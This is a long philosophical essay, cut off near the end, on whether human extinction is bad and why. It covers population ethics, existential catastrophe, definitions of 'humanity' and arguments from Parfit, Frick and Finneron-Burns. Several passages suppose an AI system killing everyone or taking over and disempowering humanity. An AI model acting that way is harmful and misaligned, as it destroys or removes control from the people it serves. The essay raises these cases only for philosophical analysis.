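# The value of humanity's survival and future in the age of transformative AI

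## What would it mean for humanity to continue or to end?

Human extinction is the disappearance of the last human beings. Philosophers who study it ask whether it would be bad, how bad and why, and their answers bear on how much people alive today ought to do, or give up, to prevent it. Mary Shelley imagined the last survivor of a worldwide plague in her novel *The Last Man* two centuries ago. Nuclear weapons later gave governments the means to kill on something like that scale, and engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence are now possible causes of extinction too. Even so, few philosophers worked on the ethics of extinction until recently.

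Extinction would be terrible because everyone would die. But Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity lasts for ages, many of them horribly and before their time. The main difference seems to be that, if humanity survives, other people will outlive them. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths alone therefore needs to explain why it matters that other people come after.

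AI might kill everyone, as plagues or bombs might, but unlike them it could also make it unclear whether humanity had ended. People might use AI to change themselves beyond recognition, or AI systems might carry on with science and government after the last person was gone. Whether either outcome would be the end of humanity or a strange new period in its history depends on what the word "humanity" covers.

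### Going extinct and being extinct

Going extinct is the process by which the last humans die, and being extinct is the state that follows, in which there are no humans. The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or can mind both. Very different processes could lead to the same state of extinction. A pandemic might kill everyone within weeks, or everyone might freely decide not to have children, in which case the last person would die of old age a century or so later.

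The philosopher Émile P. Torres uses this distinction to classify views on human extinction. On the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct harms people. Someone who holds this view can consider a worldwide massacre the worst possible catastrophe, because no other could have so many victims, and still see nothing to regret if humanity ended because everyone freely chose not to have children. On the further-loss view, being extinct is a loss in addition to any harm done in the process, so the voluntary ending would also be bad, perhaps very bad. Pro-extinctionism is the view that the absence of humans would be better than their continued existence. Nearly everyone in all three camps agrees that a violent extinction would do terrible harm to the people who died in it, but they disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards would be bad,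 good or neither.

Torres pictures the disagreement as a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of the population that dies, the vertical axis shows how bad the catastrophe is, and for simplicity every death adds the same amount. All three camps draw the same straight line upwards until the last person dies. At 100 per cent, the equivalence theorist's line goes flat, because nobody remains to suffer further harm. The further-loss theorist's line jumps. The pro-extinctionist's line turns down, because on this view a world without people is better than one where humanity continues. Pro-extinctionists disagree about how much better it is. The philosopher David Benatar appears to think a world without people is positively good, while Simon Knutsson allows that it might be very bad, though better than the alternative.

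People who think extinction involves a further loss, beyond the harm to those who die, judge its size by what they think is lost. Derek Parfit, who held that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99 per cent, would consider it enormous. Many people derive its size from a population axiology, a theory that ranks outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. A totalist, for example, adds up the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. If future lives would be good on balance and there could be a great many of them, extinction would prevent far more welfare than the dying would lose. Other people care less about the quantity of happiness than about what the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods, such as science, art and moral progress. They measure the loss by the discoveries and works that extinction would prevent.

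The graph is a sketch, and it understates how bad extinction could be on the equivalence view. People who knew that no one would follow them might despair in a way that victims of ordinary disasters do not. That despair is a harm of the process of going extinct, so an equivalence theorist can count all of it, and the line might steepen well before the end.

### Instrumental, intrinsic and final value

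If being extinct is a loss, then something valuable would be missing, and things can be valuable in different ways. Money has instrumental value because people want it for what they can get with it. A thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own nature, not on its relations to other things. Pleasure is the usual example, since its goodness seems to lie in how it feels, whatever its causes or effects. A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, rather than for what it brings about.

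Pleasure is valuable both intrinsically and for its own sake, which makes the two kinds of value easy to confuse. A historic object shows the difference. The political philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, suggests that the Great Sphinx of Giza may be so valuable precisely because there is only one. A perfect copy would have the same shape and kind of stone, but it would be neither ancient nor unique, and few people would mourn its loss as they would the original's. So the Sphinx's value depends partly on its relations to other things, such as the people who carved it and the lack of anything else like it, and is to that extent not intrinsic. Yet those who want to protect it value it for its own sake, not just for the income from tourists.

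If humanity's value were purely intrinsic, an exact duplicate of humanity would be worth just as much, and a close imitation might be worth nearly as much. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that humanity has final value. If that value, like the Sphinx's, is not purely intrinsic, a replacement could have every human ability and still lack part of what made humanity worth preserving.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

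Humanity's future could go irretrievably wrong even if humans survive. To cover such cases, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Such an outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Humanity's potential here means the range of good futures still open to it, as in Ord's (2020) *The precipice*. Ord divides existential catastrophes by the kind of future that people can no longer escape: a world without humans, a world where civilisation has collapsed and cannot recover, or a dystopia where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

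*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives examples of existential catastrophe without extinction. In one, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence, and advanced technology never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to control the entire world permanently. In a third, a change in climate permanently lowers the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. Greaves also points out that humanity will die out at some point, if only because the universe will eventually run down, so the concern is extinction that comes too early.

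"Potential" is hard to define. On the most literal reading, it is the value of the best future that remains possible. Greaves tests this reading with a global dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but has about a one per cent chance of falling. The best future is still possible, so the literal reading implies that nothing drastic has happened, which is plainly wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the regime is worth 1. The best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, but the expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability, has fallen to (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 1), or 1.99.

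A second reading of "potential", which Ord has considered, is the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can from now on. Greaves rejects this too, since lasting tyrannies are catastrophes largely because nobody expects people living under them to act as well as they can. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

Greaves explicitly assumes that premature extinction is enormously bad and uses it as the benchmark in her definitions, so an event counts as an existential catastrophe if it is roughly as bad as that or worse. A pro-extinctionist cannot use this benchmark, and it would be of little use to an equivalence theorist if the extinction were painless and nobody minded it. Both might still want a word for permanent worldwide tyranny. People who speak of existential catastrophe have usually already taken a further-loss view,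 whether or not they have argued for it.

### What "humanity" names

The simplest definition is biological. Humanity is all the living members of *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when the last of them dies. This definition is easy to apply and is probably the one most people would give.

Many philosophers who write about extinction define humanity more broadly than the species *Homo sapiens*. Finneron-Burns collects several of their definitions. Bostrom uses "humanity" for "Earth-originating intelligent life", because the boundary of a biological species may not match anything there is reason to value. He argues that if people's descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with present humans, that need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Ord includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, where a moral agent is someone who can respond to moral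 reasons. Greaves, in joint work with William MacAskill, uses "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or are not biological. A being has moral status if its interests matter in their own right. Mogensen reports that many philosophers think a being has moral status if and only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have experiences that feel good or bad.

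These broader definitions differ in some cases. Suppose a highly intelligent AI system kills everyone and then goes on building and calculating for a million years without ever being conscious. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct. Taken literally, Bostrom's phrase would still cover the system, which is intelligent and came from Earth, provided a machine can count as "life". On Greaves and MacAskill's definition, humanity would have ended, at least if moral status requires sentience. On Ord's, the answer depends on whether something that feels nothing can respond to moral reasons, which philosophers have not settled. In her own paper, Greaves requires life that is sentient as well as intelligent. She adds, however, that a takeover by an unconscious AI need not be an existential catastrophe if the system went on to create large numbers of other beings whose lives went well.

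The term "existential risk" is ambiguous in the same way. In *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Torres complained that some writers use the term to mean a threat to our species and others a threat to intelligent life in general, and that Bostrom's 2002 paper has wording to support both. As a result, two people can agree that preventing human extinction is urgent even though one hopes a new kind of being will replace *Homo sapiens* and the other sees that replacement as the disaster to prevent.

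### Cases in which the species survives

Under broad definitions, humanity could outlast the human species. Finneron-Burns also describes three cases in which the species might outlast humanity.

Finneron-Burns calls the first case Last Man Standing. A catastrophe leaves a tiny population, perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild their numbers. A classical total utilitarian would say that a few happy lives are better than none. Finneron-Burns doubts that this would comfort people who worry about extinction, and she is probably right. If humanity has ended in this case, then a few survivors are not enough for it to continue. It is unclear how many would be enough, just as it is unclear how many grains of sand make a heap.

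In The Stupid Virus, an infection removes everyone's ability to reason. The population can be as large as before, and nobody need be unhappy, but complex language, art, music and science disappear. Since the population need not shrink, the loss must be of something people were able to do. Anyone who cares chiefly about ideal goods has no reason to prefer this outcome to extinction, because achievements in art and science end either way.

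In the Hell on Earth scenario, people remain as numerous and rational as before, but every life is wretched, whether because of a ruined climate or a world tyranny. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would deny that humanity had survived. This is the least convincing of the three verdicts. It seems natural to say that humanity is suffering terribly in such a world, and to hope for its rescue, and both presuppose that humanity still exists.

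Finneron-Burns herself recognizes the alternative when she discusses Frick, who thinks there is reason to want humanity to survive in a flourishing state and not just to struggle on. Flourishing might be part of what humanity *is*, or part of what makes humanity *worth preserving*. On the second reading, humanity still exists in Hell on Earth but has lost its value. One could say the same of the two survivors and, a little less plausibly, of the people with the virus. So the cases are good evidence that people care about more than the survival of *Homo sapiens*. They are weaker evidence about when humanity itself would have ended, since someone can keep the biological definition and call all three cases existential catastrophes without extinction.

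In another of Frick's cases, humans continue to exist, but as separate generations, one after another, each starting from scratch and unaware that earlier ones ever lived. Frick concludes that the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Each generation might be numerous, clever and happy, so measuring people's abilities and welfare in any given year would not reveal the loss. But nobody could carry on an earlier generation's traditions, finish its work or remember its dead. Finneron-Burns compares humanity to a forest, which outlives every one of its trees as long as new trees replace the old. Frick's case suggests that replacing old generations with new ones may not be quite enough for humanity to continue in the full sense.

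She proposes that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this view, all three of her cases count as the end of humanity, as would a world of uploads (minds copied from human brains and run on computers) or of intelligent machines, however capable. Frick's generations are harder to classify because they have bodies and reason, but whether they have culture depends on whether a culture can exist for only one generation.

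### Who would count as human later

People may soon change themselves much faster than evolution would. Mogensen imagines a future with no human organisms left but with many billions of minds running on computers, all derived from scans of people who lived long before. Each has a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Hardly anyone would equate this outcome with a dead planet. Mogensen argues that whether to call such beings human depends on why one cares about human survival. He describes two criteria, each suited to a different reason for caring.

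One criterion is similarity, or how closely future beings resemble present people in mind and body. This is a natural concern for someone who wants to conserve a valuable thing that already exists. The scanned minds do well on mental similarity. Radically alien descendants would fail the criterion, even if they were wise and content.

The other criterion is how our descendants came to be the way they are. Someone whose main concern is that good values govern the future may not mind how strange later beings look or think, provided we could endorse the changes that led to them, especially the changes in values. Even people physically and mentally much like us might fail this test, for instance if a regime had spent centuries breeding and schooling them to want nothing except obedience.

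The second criterion would be too weak if it required only that each generation approve of its own changes. A long chain of small steps could then lead almost anywhere, including to a population that had altered itself so that it approved of everything. Mogensen's condition is stricter because it requires later people to have become alien "for the right reasons". This rules out the easy counterexamples, but nobody can apply the test without already having some view about which changes in values are improvements.

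### Why transformative AI makes the definition matter

Mogensen argues that these puzzles create fewer hard cases when we ask whether humanity will survive over a shorter period. If the period is short enough, the end of *Homo sapiens* and the end of humanity on any other sensible definition would almost certainly be the same event.

Transformative AI, meaning AI able to change human life at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could take that relief away. It might bring, within a few decades, changes that most people would place in the remote future. Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go far beyond their present biological limits. Its supporters hope that people will become, or give rise to, posthumans, beings that descend or develop from humans and have far greater capacities than any present human. Uploading might also become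 feasible. An AI successor, meaning an AI system not copied from any human, might also continue civilisation in place of humans.

The rival definitions classify posthumans, uploads and AI successors differently. Posthumans might no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*, but Bostrom would still count them as humanity. They might fail Mogensen's test of similarity but pass the test of endorsable change. Uploads would keep much of human psychology but none of human biology. An AI successor would have the weakest claim under the similarity test. Its claim under the test of endorsable change would depend heavily on how it came to be in charge, such as whether people handed over their affairs freely and with good reason or the system killed them.

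Such questions arise even if nobody dies or is replaced. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the extinction of *Homo sapiens* from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it. Disempowerment could happen gradually, as people delegate one decision after another, and they might stay alive and prosperous throughout. The species would survive, and humanity in Finneron-Burns's sense might well survive too, because people could still reason, make things and live well. It is harder to say whether humanity's potential would survive, because that depends on whether a good future still counts as open to humanity when human beings can no longer do anything to bring it about.

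## Is the end of humanity worse than the deaths it would involve?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He guessed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, since it accounts for nearly all the deaths. He thought the difference between 99 and 100 per cent was very much greater, because civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the survivors could rebuild it and keep it going for millions of years.

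Sidgwick reached a similar verdict about a case in which nobody dies early. In *The Methods of Ethics*, he allowed that one person could innocently choose not to have children, because other people would keep up the population. But if everyone refused, utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, would have to consider it "the greatest of conceivable crimes." Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, use the phrase to introduce what they consider the most common argument for making it a global priority to prevent extinction, that so many good lives would otherwise never begin.

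### What most people think

Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, points out that Parfit made both a guess about what most people believe and an ethical claim about which difference is greater. A survey can test only the guess. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested it on 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" and did not specify the cause of the deaths. They also had the lesser catastrophe kill 80 per cent of people instead of 99, so that recovery would seem plausible.

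Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and everyone dying last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 per cent and everyone dying. The researchers counted participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Different groups read different versions of the question.

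| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

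Parfit guessed correctly. With the plain wording, most people in every sample thought the first 80 per cent of deaths made the bigger difference. This seems to be partly because they concentrated on the victims, since more participants found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when people became sterile instead of dying. The sterility result is shaky, because in the American sample the difference from the plain wording narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants also seem not to have thought much about the distant future until someone mentioned it.

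The promise of a future without war, crime or depression had by far the largest effect. But that version of the question also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have responded to that loss rather than to the loss of happiness. The percentages also leave out everyone who gave a different initial ranking, which was about a third of the Oxford students in the plain version.

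Schubert and colleagues put the same question to 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad with the plain wording, and 95 per cent did when asked to suppose that the future would be good. So the question identifies people who act on Parfit's view, but it cannot show whether they hold that view because they have thought harder than others. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit, but that is weak evidence that he was right.

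In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people whether extinction within the next hundred years would be bad. Between 66 and 70 per cent in each sample said it would, compared with 78 per cent of the Americans in the 2019 study, and fewer than one in ten said it would be good. They did not repeat the comparison between near-extinction and extinction. The most popular reasons among the Americans asked to explain their answers were that all human progress would be lost, that people have a duty to protect future generations, and that the dying would suffer. The first two go beyond the harm to those who die, but neither is simply that fewer happy people would exist.

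### The argument from additional lives

Utilitarians and many others who agree with Parfit rely on an argument with roughly these premises:

1. If humanity does not go extinct soon, a vast number of people will live who would otherwise never exist.
2. On the whole, their lives will be worth living.
3. Each additional life worth living makes the world better, and the trillionth such life adds as much as the first.
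4. Nothing else that comes with humanity's survival is bad enough to outweigh the value of these lives.

Extinction would therefore be worse than the deaths alone, and how much worse depends on how many people there would have been and how well they would have lived.

Parfit was not certain of premise 2. Mogensen notes that when Parfit returned to the subject in 2011, he wrote only that our descendants *might* make the future very good. Benatar, who believes that coming into existence is always a harm, rejects the premise. Premise 4 could fail if humans went on causing enough suffering to other animals. Premise 3 has attracted the most philosophical argument, because it is a claim about value that no forecast could settle.

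The conclusion is about which outcome is better, not what anyone must do. Someone could accept all four premises and still deny that couples have a duty to increase the total by having children.

### Five hundred trillion people

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan, writing about nuclear war, estimated how many people would never be born if humanity went extinct. He supposed that humanity might otherwise last another 10 million years, a typical span for a successful species, with a steady population of 5 billion and lives of about 100 years. That makes 100,000 generations of 5 billion people, or 500 trillion in total.

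The value of these lives depends on one's population axiology. To compare several, suppose welfare is measured on a scale where zero is a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The other numbers here are invented for illustration. Each of the 5 billion people now alive would lose 5 units by dying today, for a total loss of 25 billion. Including them, 100 billion people have lived so far, and their average lifetime welfare is 6 if no catastrophe occurs. Future people will have an average welfare of 10 if things go well and 3 if things go less well, which is modest but still worth living.

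| View | Future lives average 10 | Future lives average 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Survival better by about 5 quadrillion | Survival better by about 1.5 quadrillion |
| Critical-level (level set at 4) | Survival better by about 3 quadrillion | Extinction better by about 500 trillion |
| Average | Survival better (average of about 10 against 5.75) | Extinction better (5.75 against about 3) |
| Person-affecting | Survival better by 25 billion | Survival better by 25 billion |

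The total view adds up everyone's welfare. On this view, if future lives average 10 units of welfare, the loss of future people is 200,000 times as great as the loss to those who die. This supports Parfit's verdict on the two wars. A war that kills 99 per cent of people deprives the dead of 24.75 billion units, and if the survivors fully recover, there is little further loss. Killing the remaining 1 per cent deprives them of only another 0.25 billion units, but it also prevents the 5 quadrillion that their descendants would have enjoyed.

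By the same arithmetic, fifty quadrillion people with a welfare of just over 0.1 would have more total welfare than Sagan's 500 trillion people at 10. The total view therefore ranks the world with the larger population higher, even though each person in it has a life barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Critical-level theorists avoid that conclusion by subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. If *N* future people have an average welfare of *w* and the critical level is *c*, their lives contribute *N* × (*w* − *c*). With 500 trillion people and a critical level of 4, an average welfare of 10 gives 500 trillion × 6, or 3 quadrillion. An average of 3 gives 500 trillion × (−1), so the future counts as bad even though the lives in it are worth living. On the total view, the future counts as bad only if average welfare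 is below zero.

The deaths hardly affect this result. People now alive exist whether or not extinction happens, so subtracting the critical level makes no difference for them, and their loss of 25 billion counts in full. But spread over 500 trillion future people, that loss lowers the break-even average only from 4 to 3.99995. If the average were 3.9, a critical-level theorist would still have to rank killing everyone alive above 10 million years of lives that people would be glad to have. This is hard to believe, even for someone who also finds the repugnant conclusion hard to believe.

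Another motive for the critical-level view, besides avoiding the repugnant conclusion, is that it favours long lives over short ones. With a critical level of 4, one life at 10 contributes 6, whereas two lives at 5 contribute only 2 in total. Mogensen applies this to a future that the economist Robin Hanson has predicted, in which uploads run the economy and copies that exist for minutes or hours do most of the work. Such brief lives would probably fall below any critical level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. If the copies enjoyed their work, a totalist might think this economy very good, but a critical-level theorist would have to think it a catastrophe.

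On the average view, an outcome is better if the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. Future people raise the value of the world only if their average welfare is higher than everyone else's, and their number makes little difference. With a welfare of 10 each, Sagan's 500 trillion future people would bring the overall average to almost exactly 10, while only 5 trillion would bring it to about 9.92.

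On the average view, the value of humanity's survival also depends on the distant past. Parfit objected that a couple deciding whether to have a child would need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. He also imagined a hell in which tyrants torture most of the population and will torture any new children slightly less. Having those children would raise average wellbeing, so the average view implies that it would make the world better. If the average includes wild animals, which have always greatly outnumbered humans, it may already be below zero. In that case, even human lives not worth living could raise it.

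On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Extinction would be worse for the 5 billion people who die, but not for the 500 trillion who never exist, since there is nobody for it to be worse for. The loss is then 25 billion units, whatever the future would have been like, plus any despair and other suffering as humanity dies out. The war that kills 99 per cent of people would cause a loss of 24.75 billion units. Someone with this view will disagree with Parfit about the two wars and accept the equivalence view, unless some other value is involved.

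### Is it good to add happy people?

The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we have moral reason to make people happy, but no moral reason to create happy people. Many people share this view. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, few of their friends will think the world is worse for it. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans whether a new happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, just above the midpoint of 4.

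The economist and philosopher John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality. It holds that adding a person to the world, other things equal, makes the world neither better nor worse. Broome does not ultimately accept the intuition, but he gives a good example of how natural it is. When governments estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people whose lives the roads will save and ignore those people's descendants, who will have far more welfare in total. Frick cites the example in defence of neutrality.

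Beard and Kaczmarek think a better explanation of the road case is that nobody knows what the descendants' lives will be like. They point out that planners also ignore descendants whose lives will be miserable, and hardly anyone is neutral about creating miserable people. When we know how a policy will affect people not yet conceived, as with research to prevent inherited disabilities, we count the effect. But that research mostly changes how well future people live, and a defender of neutrality can care about that without thinking it good for there to be more of them. The medical example therefore does little to refute neutrality, though the road example still supports it less than Frick hopes.

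Broome himself objects that neutrality gives absurd results when combined with modest assumptions. Suppose first that "neither better nor worse" means "exactly as good". Anna has a welfare of 5, and we could add Ben with a welfare of 5 or 6. Neutrality implies that either outcome would be exactly as good as Anna existing alone, so the two would be equally good. But the outcome in which Ben has 6 is plainly better, since Ben is better off and Anna's welfare is the same.

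A defender of neutrality can answer that the worlds with Ben are not *equal* in value to the world without him but *incomparable* with it. This avoids the contradiction, but Broome has a further case:

| World | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Anna alone | 5 | does not exist |
| Unequal pair | 5 | 1 |
| Equal pair | 4 | 4 |

The equal pair is better than the unequal pair, because the same people exist and their total welfare is higher and equally shared. By neutrality, the unequal pair is not worse than Anna alone, so the equal pair is not worse than Anna alone either. Yet Anna has one unit less welfare in the equal pair than she has alone, which is bad, and the only other difference is that Ben exists, which is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things in this way, and he takes this as a reason to give it up. Frick and several others instead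 give up the principle that a bad change plus a neutral change must add up to a bad one.

People sometimes argue that anyone who denies the value of adding happy lives should welcome extinction, because a few future people will surely be wretched and the happy majority would count for nothing. Mogensen shows that greediness blocks this argument. If adding happy lives can stop bad things from making the world worse overall, it can do the same when the bad things are wretched lives. But it can also stop good things from making the world better overall. Suppose Anna's welfare would rise from 5 to 6 if Ben were added at 1. A world with both at 5 would be better than that one, but by neutrality it would not be better than a world with Anna alone at 5. So raising Anna's welfare to 6 and adding Ben at 1 does not, taken together, make the world better.

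This is a problem for people who reject premise 3 but want humanity to survive for some other reason, such as the achievements of future artists and scientists. Those achievements require many additional people, and the neutrality of adding those people might absorb the value of the achievements. Extinction would then be neither better nor worse than survival. A defender of neutrality could limit how much good an added life can absorb, but would need to explain why the limit falls where it does.

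Frick has a different objection, which applies even if adding happy people is good. The argument from additional lives counts people regardless of when they live. If 500 trillion people all lived in the next century, spread across many planets, and humanity then ended, the total view would rank this outcome equal to Sagan's 10 million years of human history with the same number of equally good lives. Many people who want humanity to survive would see a great difference between the two. A totalist can fairly reply that nobody has a way of fitting so many people into one century, so in practice the best way to have more people is to avoid extinction. But on this reply, survival still matters only as a means to having more people. Premise 3 therefore does not capture why people would prefer the long history to the crowded century.

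### Who could complain?

Some philosophers deny that morality is about producing the best outcome. T. M. Scanlon, the best-known contractualist, thinks an act is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. In his view, people can reasonably reject a principle only because of what it would mean for individuals, not because the world as a whole would contain less value. So destroying humanity is wrong only if someone could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.

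In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns argues that people who never exist cannot object to extinction. We wrong people by disregarding their interests, and if we do not create a person, there is nobody whose interests we have disregarded. Existence is a condition of having interests, rather than an interest itself. She also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, because almost all of it prevents some people from existing. She concludes that causing extinction can be wrong only because of its effects on people who do exist, such as cutting their lives short. It is hard to see who would be wronged if everybody freely agreed to have no children and was content with the result.

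Beard and Kaczmarek reply with an idea from Parfit's last paper, that existence can be *good for* a person without being *better for* that person than never existing. On this view, if we create someone with a happy life, we benefit that person, and if we don't, we fail to give a benefit we could have given. A contractualist who considers only burdens therefore leaves out people's interest in benefits. Beard and Kaczmarek add that Finneron-Burns would probably agree that we can wrong people by creating them if their lives will be nothing but misery. If so, existence can matter morally for the person created, and they see no reason to count only the bad cases.

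There is a reason to treat the two cases differently, though a contractualist may not find it decisive. A miserable person we create can demand a justification from us, but if we don't create the happy person, nobody exists to demand one. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that the happy person in the outcome we did not choose can object. That answer is enough only if we owe justification to people who would have existed, and contractualists started from the idea of people living together on terms they can justify to each other. Beard and Kaczmarek accept that their argument will not force a contractualist to change sides, and claim only that contractualism leaves the question open.

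Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, contractualism would not give possible people the enormous combined weight they have on the total view. Scanlon considers each person's objection without adding them together, so 500 trillion possible people would have no stronger case than the one among them with the strongest objection. Beard and Kaczmarek also allow that a possible person's claim to a happy existence may count for less than an actual person's claim to be better off. A contractualist could therefore accept that possible people have claims and still let the living put their own serious needs first.

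### Sooner or later

The discussion so far has compared extinction with survival, but humanity cannot survive forever. *A good exit* (Handfield) points out that the real alternative to extinction soon is extinction later. The philosopher James Lenman asked why the date should matter. No matter when it lives, he argued, the last generation will suffer and see its projects come to nothing. Since this must happen to some generation, it makes no obvious difference from an impersonal point of view whether it happens to us or to people a million years from now.

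A totalist can easily answer Lenman's challenge. The last generation may suffer just as much whether the end comes soon or a million years from now, but the later end would allow another 50 trillion people to live first, at Sagan's rate of 5 billion a century. So the challenge is really for those who do not think that additional lives make the world better.

Some of them still have a reason to want the end to come later. Lenman compares people who learn that they will be the last generation to a couple who hoped for children and discover they cannot have any. Much of what people work for needs successors to carry it on, so an early end would damage the lives of those who expected successors. Handfield points out that this always counts in favour of delay. Postponing extinction benefits the people who would otherwise have been last, and it makes nobody worse off, because the new last generation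 would not otherwise have existed. But the benefit goes mainly to whichever generation is near the end, so this consideration gives people living long before it little reason to make sacrifices. Handfield also thinks that impartial reasons will eventually favour ending the species, because circumstances in which a further generation would make things worse become more and more likely to arise.

Another reply to Lenman draws on theories of why death is bad for the person who dies. On the most widely accepted account, death harms people by depriving them of good years they would otherwise have had. Dying at twenty is therefore harmful even though everyone dies eventually. In the same way, extinction might be bad because it deprives humanity of good centuries, even though humanity would have ended anyway.

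To measure the deprivation, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Mogensen borrows an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, in which a young woman steps in front of a bus and dies. If we imagine that the bus still hits her but she survives for a few painful weeks, her death seems to deprive her of almost nothing. McMahan instead imagines that the accident never happened. Mogensen recommends doing the same for extinction, by imagining its cause removed as completely as possible and asking how history would have gone.

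Removing one cause of extinction does not guarantee that humanity will last 10 million years. If humanity faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction from other causes in every century, it could expect to last only about another 100 centuries. With 5 billion people in each, the expected number of future people would be about 500 billion instead of 500 trillion. On the total view, with lives averaging 10, the loss of future lives would be 200 times the loss to those who die, instead of 200,000 times. That is still a very large loss, but Sagan's figure holds only if the risk falls to almost zero and stays there.

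The comparison with death also fails in one important way, because the woman killed by the bus would herself have enjoyed the years she lost. If humanity ends early, the people who would have enjoyed the later centuries never exist, and nobody now alive would have lived to see most of those centuries. Extinction can deprive someone of them only if it is a loss when happy people never exist, as premise 3 implies, or if humanity itself is something whose history can end too soon.

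## Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

People can regret that a language is dying even if its last speakers are fluent in another and will be no worse off without it. They may want people to go on speaking it without wanting it to spread. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick argues that we can value humanity in a similar way. He thinks humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that this gives us a reason to prevent extinction regardless of how many happy people would live if humanity survived.

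### Frick's argument from final value

The argument's first step is that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as cultures, wonders of nature and great works of art are. Frick bases this on humans' ability to use complex language, think rationally, respond to moral reasons, create and appreciate art and music, acquire scientific knowledge, and have a sense of history. The second step, as Fanciullo (2024) explains in *Why prevent human extinction?*, is that anyone who responds properly to such value will be disposed to ensure that the valuable thing survives. Samuel Scheffler also connects valuing something with wanting it to last. If someone called a cathedral magnificent but did not care whether it burned down, we would wonder what they meant by "magnificent".

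This disposition does not include wanting as much of the thing as possible. Consider two futures, each 10 million years long, in which everyone flourishes equally. One has 5 billion people alive at any time and the other has 50 billion. The larger population has ten times as much total welfare, but Frick's argument gives no reason to prefer it, because humanity survives and flourishes in both. Mogensen thinks this explains why most people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want to maximise its population at any given time.

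The second step is open to doubt, because some things with final value should not last as long as possible. A concert can be valuable for its own sake, but wanting it to go on forever would miss the point. Frick's argument requires humanity to be more like a language than a concert. The abilities he lists give this comparison some support, since science, art and moral thought have no obvious finishing point. That support would be weaker if people ever ran out of worthwhile things to discover or make.

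### The forest and its trees

Finneron-Burns objects that Frick's argument conflates the value of humanity with the value of individual humans. Frick says that cherishing or protecting a thing with final value does not commit us to wanting more instances of it. But she argues that there cannot be more instances of humanity, since even separate populations on several planets would together make up one humanity. So she thinks his remark must be about individual humans, whose value we can respect without creating more of them. Yet if nobody creates more humans, humanity dies out. Frick has confirmed to her that he does not intend this conclusion.

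The difficulty arises because humans die, so humanity, like the forest in Finneron-Burns's comparison, needs new members to last, whereas the Great Sphinx can last without new Sphinxes. Finneron-Burns asks whether humanity could instead be something separate from its members that we could prolong without them.

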